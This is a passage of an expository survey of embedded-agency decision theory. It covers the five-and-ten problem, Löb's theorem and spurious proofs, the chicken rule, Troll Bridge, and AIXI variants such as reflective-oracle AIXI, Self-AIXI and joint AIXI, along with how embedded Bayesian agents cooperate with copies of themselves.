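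1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This is surprising because the obvious proof has x = 5 and y = 10, which would lead the agent to the third line, where it takes the $10. The second line looks like a harmless precaution in case the $5 turns out to be better.

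One reason is that in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is therefore true of any agent that takes the $5.

The other reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that a statement P is true if P is provable. According to the theorem, the system can then prove P itself. With □P standing for "P is provable", this is

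□(□P → P) → □P.

As nLab's *Löb's theorem* explains, a statement is provable if it can be proved on the assumption that it is provable. This is surprising because a proof system is supposed to prove only truths, so we might expect it to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only when it can also prove P itself.

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0". The argument runs:

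1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search will eventually find a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the $5.
3. The world then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is also true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out too. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
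7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical error, and its conclusion is true, because the agent does take the $5. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent goes wrong only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

Löb's original theorem is about proofs of any length, while a real agent has limited time. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version for limited proof searches, so a time limit alone doesn't remove the problem. Critch also shows that programs able to write proofs about each other can use the same kind of circular proof to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

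### Is the program rigged?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to a version in which the agent searches for one particular statement and acts only if it finds a proof. Such an agent isn't trying to maximise anything, so its poor performance is unsurprising. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is less open to this objection, because it considers every combination of payoffs and takes the $10 by default. But it still treats the two options unequally. In the comments on the online version of *Embedded Agency*, a reader asks why the same argument doesn't prove that taking the $5 yields nothing. Demski answers that it would if the program checked for proofs in favour of the $10 first. Any search must follow some order, and the programmer may not realise that the order can affect which statements are true.

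An agent that acts on the first comparison it can prove, starting with the shortest proofs, takes the $10 here. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows how easily this can change. Suppose the world runs a long, pointless calculation before paying out the $10. The genuine proof that the $10 is better has to follow that calculation, which makes the proof longer. The spurious proof doesn't have to follow the calculation, because it concerns an act the agent doesn't take, so it stays short and the agent may find it first.

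Slepnev also describes an agent that receives a proof from another program, checks it, and, if the proof is valid, takes the act identified as best. The other program can use Löb's theorem to supply a valid proof that the worse act is best, so checking the proof for errors does not protect the agent.

*The 5-and-10 Problem and the Tiling Agents Formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) traces the problem to comparing acts. Consider an agent that takes an act only after proving that it will yield at least $7. If the agent proved this about taking the $5, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so a system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof. This agent needs to be right only about the act it takes, whereas an agent that looks for the best act also needs to be right about the acts it rejects, and it can't test those beliefs because it never takes those acts.

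Real agents often can't find the best act, as an ideal agent would. Fallenstein shows that the problem also affects a more modest agent, which takes a fallback option unless it proves that another option is better. If the fallback is to take the $10, a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields $1 is enough to make the agent take the $5.

### A small chance of doing otherwise

Perhaps an agent should never be certain what it will do. It may know its program perfectly, but it can't know that its hardware will run the program correctly. Every act then has a probability above zero, and the formula no longer gives 0/0.

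Demski and Garrabrant reply that a defined value can still be a bad one. They imagine an agent that is confident it will take the left of two paths. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would make it insane and cause other things to go badly too. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and the damage costs 100. If the agent goes right, it is certainly damaged, so going right has an expected value of 10 − 100 = −90. The agent therefore goes left, and going right would be a sign of damage only because the agent otherwise goes left.

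Uncertainty may not block the spurious proof either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can apply the same reasoning to that case.

A stronger remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally by acting at random with a small probability ε, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. An agent that faces the same choice many times will then sometimes take the $10 and learn that it yields $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule by which an agent that is too sure of its next act does something else.

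Exploration can be dangerous, because some acts are irreversible. Garrabrant notes in the comments that an exploring agent might shut itself off. An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploring, as Demski and Garrabrant show with an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A single random theft may go unpredicted and unpunished, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer would recognize an agent that steals whenever this seems profitable, and wouldn't hire it. As in Newcomb's problem, part of the environment responds to how the agent decides, so the agent can't learn from a random act how the environment would respond to a deliberate one.

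To avoid the losses that exploration causes, one commenter proposes giving the agent an infinitely small chance of acting otherwise, which never matters in practice but keeps the calculation defined. Garrabrant responds with a case in which two copies of the agent each take a bill, and both get nothing if they take different ones. The agent can no longer prove what it will do itself, but a spurious proof that its copy takes the $5 would make the $10 look worthless. The commenter replies that the copy has the same tiny chance of acting otherwise, so no such proof exists. Garrabrant's broader objection is that the proposal treats the agent's own choice differently from the rest of the world, which assumes a boundary between them.

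### Doing what one has proved one won't do

Levi held that people can't predict their own choices while they are making them. A programmer can impose something similar on a program. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that follows three steps, the first of which he credits to Vladimir Nesov:

1. If the proof system proves that the agent won't take some act, take that act immediately.
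2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that the system can prove would follow from it.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is known as the chicken rule, after the game of chicken. Suppose the system proved that taking the $10 yields nothing. It can also prove, from the world's code, that taking the $10 yields $10. Together, these results prove that the agent won't take the $10. But the chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, this can't happen, so it contains no spurious proof and the agent never has to apply the rule.

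This solution assumes that the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, and that the payoff of each act is provable. It also assumes that the agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, so that the agent can find out whether a proof exists without searching forever.

*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) removes the oracle. Its agent goes through proofs in order of length, and if it finds a proof that it won't take an act, it immediately takes that act. If the shortest proof of what an act yields has n steps, a consistent system can't prove within n steps that the agent won't take the act. The agent therefore can't dismiss an act as impossible before finding its payoff. The post still assumes that every payoff is provable, and it doesn't claim that this method excludes every kind of spurious proof.

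Another solution changes the order of the search. The agent in Soares and Fallenstein (2015), *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, starts with the best outcome and looks for an act that provably leads to it. If it finds none, it tries the second-best outcome, and so on. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10, proves that taking the $10 leads to that outcome, and takes it. If the system could prove that the agent won't take some act, it could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a falsehood. A spurious proof would therefore give the agent a reason to take the rejected act instead of a reason to avoid it.

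This agent also needs an oracle and provable outcomes, so it can't handle a world with real randomness. Its method is also unreliable for judging other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always picks the lowest of three payoffs. An evaluator using this method can prove that the program won't pick the middle payoff, infer that picking it would yield the highest payoff, and wrongly recommend it.

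Demski calls the best-outcome-first search a "pretty good tool" in the comments, but it has trouble with *Troll Bridge*, which Demski described in 2019 and credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, here because its proof system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It would then cross only if it had also proved that crossing yields something better, which would make its system inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. Crossing therefore yields −10 if the agent can prove that it does. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing yields −10, and it stays put.

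Demski accepts that not crossing is reasonable for an agent that insists on proof, because it can't prove that its own system is consistent. But an agent that weighs probabilities and uses a version of the chicken rule also refuses to cross if the troll punishes crossings caused by that rule. It refuses even if the penalty for the explosion is only 0.000001, because it is certain that the explosion would happen if it crossed. A learning agent may cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

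One commenter thinks the agent's reasoning is sane, because an agent that proved its own consistency would be inconsistent. Demski replies with a comparison to chess. A player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane. A player who first assumes that only an insane person would make the move, and that an insane person would play the rest of the game badly, could reject a winning move. This seems right about chess, but the troll responds to whether the agent is insane, which no chess position does.

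### A hole in the shape of the agent

The five-and-ten problem looks easy from the outside because we can put in an agent that takes the $5, then one that takes the $10, and compare what they get. Demski and Garrabrant argue that being able to swap agents means we have already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", which they call most of the work. The agent inside the problem already fills that hole. It runs one particular program and can't observe what would happen if a different program were in its place.

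In this problem, making the same division inside the agent does remove the difficulty. Demski agrees in the comments that an agent would take the $10 if it ignored its own code and thought only about the environment. A proposal discussed in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* does roughly this by hiding the agent's code from the part that searches for proofs, and a commenter points out that this restores the barrier between the agent and everything else. Demski wants to do without such a barrier.

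Causal decision theory separates the agent from its environment with Pearl's "do" operation, which disconnects an act from its causes. An agent can therefore evaluate taking the $5 even if its program ensures that it won't. The operation would also solve the cosmic-ray case, since going right doesn't damage any circuits. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone first has to draw a diagram in which the agent's act is a single item. An accurate description of a computer contains many transistors but nothing labelled "act", and an agent spread over several machines is even harder to mark off.

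The world program in the five-and-ten problem mentions the agent's choice by name, so the boundary between agent and environment is clear. Slepnev, replying to comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, says that an agent may instead have to find itself, and any copies of itself, in code that doesn't mark this boundary. His agent can do this if it can prove that the code is equivalent to a version that does. The case for doing without a fixed boundary is therefore much stronger in worlds with copies and predictors than in the five-and-ten problem.

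### Why do people take the $10?

A reader of the online version asks what the difficulty is, since people can think about their own actions and still take the $10. Demski replies in the comments that people may also have absurd beliefs about the act they reject, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5. These beliefs are harmless because they concern the worse act, but a formal agent can get stuck with absurd beliefs about the better one. It seems hard for a person to get stuck this way, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people are doing something that nobody yet knows how to write down.

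Other commenters suggest what it might be. One describes being "selectively blind" to some facts when imagining an alternative, such as the fact that a money-lover wouldn't choose it. Demski finds this plausible and says the task is to specify which facts to ignore to get reliably good results. Another commenter thinks people reason with a simplified model of themselves and fill it in with other people's experience. For example, someone can know that driving after a sleepless night is dangerous without having tried it. This would explain how people can assess acts they never take, but a new kind of machine might have no similar machines to learn from.

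A more hostile commenter blames the design of the agent. Systems built on strict logic are notoriously brittle, and engineers have largely replaced them with probabilistic systems that learn from data. This is a good reply to the spurious proof, because a program that only learns from rewards, and never reasons about its own code, can't be misled by one. But such a program still has to learn what the $10 is worth. If it never takes the $10, it depends on exploration to find out, and exploration misled the security guard. Demski and Garrabrant also say they don't expect intelligent machines to fail this way. They use the example because it shows that nobody has a general account of what it means for an act to have consequences, even when everything about the world is known.

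A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* diagnoses the problem more precisely, saying that the agent uses the "if" of formal logic where it needs the "if" of "what would happen if". *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly objects to inferring what an act is worth from the fact that one has chosen it. Both seem correct, and they explain why the proof is no reason to take the $5. But they don't explain how to calculate what would happen if an agent that is part of the world took a given action.

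Perhaps no such calculation is uniquely correct, because agents make up the alternatives they choose between. Demski and Garrabrant accept this possibility but don't think it removes the puzzle, since intelligent agents still do something that leads to good decisions. An agent that imagines getting nothing if it takes the $10 ends up with $5, while one that imagines getting $10 ends up with $10. Even if both agents made up these outcomes, a designer would still need to know how to build the second one.

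## AIXI and its successors: moving an ideal decision-maker into its world

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run. Unlike the agent in the five-and-ten problem, which knows everything about its world, AIXI knows nothing about its world at first and has to learn from experience. It is the purest form of the interaction view. At each step, it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI is only a rule that turns the history of actions and percepts into the next action.

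### The formula from the inside out

If the interaction lasts for m steps, AIXI's action at step t is

argmax_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p))

where a stands for an action, e for a percept and r for the reward in that percept. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The letter p stands for a program that could be the environment. Such a program takes the agent's actions as input and produces percepts as output, and it counts only if it reproduces every percept so far. Its length in bits is ℓ(p), so each extra bit halves its weight. The combined weight of all the programs that would produce a certain series of percepts is the probability of that series, up to a scaling factor.

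AIXI multiplies this by the rewards in the series, then works backwards from the last step. It averages over percepts, because the environment determines them, and maximizes over actions, because AIXI will choose them.

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, and AIXI can press a button twice more.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of the total | Red button pays | Blue button pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
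| P | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/3 | 5 | 0 |
| Q | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/3 | 5 | 12 |

With one press left, red is worth 5 and blue 1/3 × 12 = 4, so AIXI would press red. With two presses left, starting with red teaches it nothing, and the total is 10. Starting with blue reveals which program is right. AIXI then presses blue again if it received 12 and switches to red if it received 0:

1/3 × (12 + 12) + 2/3 × (0 + 5) ≈ 11.3.

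AIXI therefore tries blue first. It explores when the information is worth more than it costs, without a separate rule such as epsilon-exploration.

The real AIXI considers every possible program. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) builds the same agent from candidate environments that may involve chance, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

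### AIXI as a standard

AIXI gives a precise meaning to acting well in an unknown world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a classical bound on how badly a learner like AIXI can predict. If the learner starts by giving the true environment a weight of 2^(−100), its expected total loss over all time is at most 100 bits more than that of a predictor who knew the environment from the start. (Giving a probability of one half to an event that was certain to happen loses one bit.) The bound holds even if the environment never repeats itself, depends on its whole past or changes its pattern over time.

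The programming language is one of the formula's few adjustable settings. In another language, Q might take 3 bits and P 4. Blue would then be worth 8 on a single press, and AIXI would choose it. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, so enough evidence outweighs the difference, but AIXI's early choices can depend on it. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that a prior expresses assumptions about the world that nobody can justify absolutely, and that in this sense no prior is universal. AIXI is then the ideal agent only relative to the prior it starts with.

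### A button that damages the machine

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a dualist that believes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Suppose the machine running AIXI also has a green button that pays 7 but damages the machine's processor, so that on the next step the machine presses a grey button that pays nothing. AIXI still values green at 12, which is the 7 plus the best it could do afterwards, 5 for red. This is more than the 11.3 for blue, so AIXI presses green and ends up with 7.

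AIXI does consider programs in which every button stops giving reward after green is pressed, and if it gave them enough weight, it would not press green. But those programs describe broken buttons, so if AIXI has good evidence that the buttons work, it has no way left to represent the actual danger. Similarly, the closest it can come to representing its own destruction is a program that stops sending percepts.

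Moving the boundary between agent and environment inward solved the problem of the driver with the unreliable arm by making the arm part of the environment. Here the part at risk is the decision process, and if the modeller moves that into the environment too, nothing remains to be the agent.

AIXI's second fault is that its choices are harder to compute than the environments it considers. A computer can approximate each candidate environment with estimates of its probabilities that only rise towards the true values. It can't approximate AIXI's choices in this way. It could eventually settle on choices within a small margin of AIXI's, but there would be no way to tell when it had finished. AIXI's candidates therefore exclude any world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI, so the guarantee of learning no longer applies when AIXI interacts with another AIXI.

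### Three ways into the world

In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed several degrees of "space-time embedded intelligence". In the most extreme version, the agent is only bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe can damage or destroy it by overwriting those bits like any others. To Wyeth and Hutter, this version seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. It also has no obvious place for the agent to make a choice. If the universe's program updates the agent's bits, the only decision left is which bits to write at the start, and a designer makes that decision, as in Russell and Subramanian's work.

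A less drastic approach gives the agent and its candidate environments the same computing power. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano made this possible in 2015 with the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers queries about programs that can themselves query it. As *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains, each query tests whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

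The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case in which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

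Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this device to define a reflective AIXI, whose candidate environments can contain other reflective AIXIs. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a computer can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because it suggests a way to approximate the agent with a program whose results improve the longer it runs. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own program.

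Elliot Catt and colleagues took a third approach in 2023 with Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment and has separate beliefs about each. For each possible next action, it predicts what would happen if it then acted as it expects to, and it picks the action with the best predicted result. As it learns to predict that it will keep choosing actions this way, its predictions start to include the effects of planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Under certain assumptions, it eventually does as well as AIXI.

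Self-prediction can help with the green button, but only if Self-AIXI gives enough weight, before it has ever pressed green, to the hypothesis that it will press grey afterwards. It then values green at about 7 and presses something else.

One of the assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues did not prove that any particular set of policies meets this condition, but Wyeth and others later found one that does, using reflective oracles. Another assumption limits how much worse the agent's predicted behaviour may be after an unusual action. Meulemans and colleagues show that this second assumption fails for agents that start from the Solomonoff prior.

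### Learning from one's own action

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Without this separation, an agent has beliefs about whole histories of actions and percepts, and it must infer from those beliefs what each action would lead to. Everitt, Leike and Hutter extended causal and evidential decision theory to series of choices for this purpose.

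Suppose a factory installs a cautious program in most of the robots it sends to icy buildings and a bold program in most of those it sends elsewhere. A robot doesn't know which program it has or whether its floor is icy.

| | Icy floor | Dry floor |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious program, which moves slowly | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bold program, which moves fast | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A dry floor is worth 10 to the robot, and moving slowly is worth 1 on either floor because it breaks fewer things. Under the evidential rule, the robot updates its beliefs on the action it is considering. Moving slowly would be evidence of ice, so the chance of a dry floor is 0.2 if the robot moves slowly and 0.8 if it moves fast. Moving slowly is therefore worth 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 3, and moving fast is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Under the causal rule, the robot updates only on percepts. The chance of a dry floor stays at 0.5 whatever it does,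 so moving slowly is worth 6 and moving fast is worth 5.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter describe a second evidential rule, under which the agent conditions on its whole intended policy, including later actions. All three rules agree when an agent's actions carry no information about its surroundings beyond their effects, as a dualistic agent assumes.

### Joint AIXI and the echo

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to put AIXI into its world. Their agent, joint AIXI, treats the whole history of actions and percepts as the output of one unknown program and plans by the evidential rule of updating on each action. Researchers had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

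The test environment echoes the agent. The action is 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the action. AIXI learns this easily because the echo is one of its candidate environments. If the echo has a weight of 1/16, AIXI gives a correct series of echoes a probability of at least 1/16, whatever actions it takes and however many.

Joint AIXI has no such protection. Each of its candidates gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts both the actions and the percepts, so a candidate that is right about the echo can lose weight because it predicts the actions badly. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some series of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole series of correct echoes falls to zero. This would happen to an agent that kept giving the right echo a probability of only 0.9, since 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

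The proof relies on a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. They used the predictor's forecasts to choose the bits that are not repeats, so that infinitely often the probability it gives to the repeated bit falls short of 1 by at least a fixed margin.

Part of the trouble comes from programs that stop or run for ever without producing another bit. Because of them, the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Suppose the agent gives the echo a probability of 0.6 and the opposite bit a probability of 0. Dividing both by their total, 0.6, raises the echo's probability to 1. With this correction, called normalisation, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses its actions. It is not known whether it also learns to predict environments that involve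 chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

Kusum answers the corresponding question for a predictor with a reflective oracle. This predictor learns the echo whatever the free bits are, and with probability 1 it also learns rules that involve chance. The proof compares it with a second predictor that follows the rule wherever the rule applies and copies the first predictor's forecasts everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, the second predictor is among the first one's candidates, so the first can do worse than the second only by a limited amount. If the rule and the fixed overhead take 100 bits to describe, the expected number of forecasts that miss the correct probability by more than 0.1 is below 3,500 in all of history. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can't include such a candidate, because its own forecasts are harder to compute than its candidates.

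Kusum's result covers prediction but not an agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge a similar limit to their negative result. They let an adversary choose the actions because joint AIXI's own choices are too hard to compute for useful analysis. In practice, joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a series that defeats it. For example, an agent that does well in the echo environment will mostly choose 1, and an endless run of 1s is easy to predict. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to model environments separately from the agent.

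They also mention a compromise in which an environment is first extracted from each joint candidate and these environments are then combined. The agent's actions then no longer change the weights. This mixture gives every environment that AIXI considers at least a fixed fraction of its weight in AIXI, so the mixture can learn the echo.

### Beliefs about universes that contain the believer

Meulemans and colleagues also let an agent predict its own actions, but they start from worlds with several agents. Their "embedded Bayesian agent" has beliefs about universes, each a complete description of how the agent and everything around it behave, including how they learn. The agent updates these beliefs on its own actions as well as its percepts.

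Its beliefs about itself and its surroundings can then be linked. If w is the agent's probability for a universe made up of its own policy π and an environment ν, the degree of functional similarity between the two is

S = log( w(π and ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ).

S is zero when knowing the policy would give the agent no information about the environment. If S is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves just like a dualistic one. In the robot example, the cautious program and the icy floor have S = log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. Meulemans and colleagues are more interested in similarities between agents. These can arise because the agents have a common origin, like two copies of one AI model, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem.

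Suppose the robot faces another robot instead of a floor, and each must cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With the same probabilities as before, the two robots choose the same action 80% of the time. Under the evidential rule, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Under the causal rule, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2.

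Agents don't need to know in advance that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that play this game repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is its copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same range of policies. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once its probability of facing a copy exceeds one half. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn at random would have defected in every round so far. After a series of mutual defections, the probability of facing a copy is

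α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

If α is 0.2, the game might go like this:

| Round | m | Probability of facing a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | defect |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | defect |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | cooperate |

From then on they always cooperate. But this outcome depends on what they believed before the first round. If half of all policies would keep defecting forever against a defector, m never falls below 0.5, the probability of facing a copy never exceeds one third, and the agents never cooperate.

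Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a high α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. They also prove that the Solomonoff prior always links agents to their surroundings, sometimes to an arbitrarily high degree. But the length argument compares a copy with only one particular different agent, and there are many such agents, so their combined initial weight may well exceed the copy's. The simplicity of the copy hypothesis mostly matters later, as matching actions accumulate and rule out the alternatives.

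### A grain of truth

An embedded Bayesian agent can learn reliably only if its beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning roughly that they give the true universe a positive weight. If they do, the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions converge on the truth. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent. Changing the agent's beliefs changes what it does, which changes the universe those beliefs have to contain.

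Meulemans and colleagues meet the requirement in two ways. The first uses reflective oracles, which can arbitrarily divide up the missing probability of a program that never finishes, and this distorts the agent's beliefs. The second uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions and leaves the missing probability out, but it requires all agents to start with the same prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

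When such agents play a repeated game, they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Agents that share the same beliefs about universes also approach a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which they agree on what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. Cooperation between copies can be an equilibrium of both kinds, but it is never a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best if the others' policies stay fixed.

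However, the subjective equilibrium rules out almost nothing once agents must also learn what their rewards will be. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is then an equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent convinced that any unusual action would be catastrophic never tries one, so it never finds out that it is wrong. The agent in the five-and-ten problem is stuck in the same way, though because of a spurious proof rather than an unlucky prior.

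Agents that plan fully also make little use of their knowledge of themselves. In what Meulemans and colleagues call the embedded best response, the agent ignores its predictions of its own actions and searches through all possible policies, as AIXI does. This agent can therefore still make the mistake of pressing the green button. When it evaluates pressing green and then red, it considers only universes in which it presses red after green. Green did no damage in those universes, so the agent again values green at 12. Their one-step planner can avoid the mistake because it relies on its predictions of its own actions, as Self-AIXI does.

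### Is cooperation worth the price?

Meulemans and colleagues use the evidential rule in embedded best responses because it opens up new ways to cooperate and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that the rule leads to good decisions. The first counts in the rule's favor only if cooperating with a copy is right, which causal theorists deny, and the second is about convenience. With the same probabilities, the robot that cooperates because its partner is probably similar would also rush across the floor in the hope that this makes ice less likely.

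An agent can believe it is part of the world without reasoning this way. If it updates its beliefs only on percepts, as the causal rule requires, it will move slowly and defect against its copy. Functional decision theory is meant to recommend moving slowly and cooperating, but Meulemans and colleagues leave it out because it is hard to formalise for long series of choices.

The evidential link is also weakest where the agent most needs it, because an agent that can predict its own actions learns nothing new from taking them. Two copies that have cooperated for a thousand rounds have plenty of evidence about what happens when they cooperate, but none about what would happen if one of them now defected. Their reason to keep cooperating therefore depends on their priors about what would follow a defection.

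Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary, dualistic Bayesian agent also learns to cooperate with its copy if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment repeats its actions. The agent then falsely believes that its cooperation causes the copy to cooperate, and no observation ever corrects this belief. The researchers think a large weight is harder to justify for this hypothesis than for a universe with two identical agents. But a program that repeats its input is very short, so AIXI would give it a fair amount of weight from the start. The embedded agent's main advantage in cooperating with a copy is therefore that it correctly understands why cooperation works.

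### Agents of limited size

Models with oracles and unlimited planning also leave out the fact that the agent is smaller than the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from this fact. Its example of an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and the colours of its eight neighbours. These rules are enough to carry out any computation, so a large enough group of cells could run an agent.

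Some of the agent's cells store its internal state, and others serve as its inputs and outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the outside world can affect the internal state only through the input cells, the group of cells is equivalent to an agent with a memory in the ordinary reinforcement learning loop. The boundary between agent and environment is then part of a world that runs by a single set of rules. The model also covers damage, since an input that scrambles the agent's memory is still an input. Because the agent has finitely many cells, there are always some patterns of behaviour it can't produce.

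This model needs no oracles, but it doesn't specify how the agent should choose between its options. The agent's outputs follow from its state and inputs, and a reward is optional. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest a different goal, "interactivity", which is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity that remains given its past behaviour. An agent scores highly if its behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past. They prove that, for a practical version of this measure, a larger agent can score higher and an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could.

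They tested this version with small neural networks whose only input was their own previous actions. Linear networks kept up their interactivity and improved with more layers, while the more usual nonlinear networks collapsed. This result is useful to researchers who want programs to keep learning, but it doesn't show that interactivity is worth pursuing for its own sake.

The model also does not determine which cells make up the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues choose a fixed set of cells, but some patterns in the Game of Life move. A glider, a pattern of five black cells, travels diagonally across the grid and soon leaves any finite set of cells chosen to contain it.
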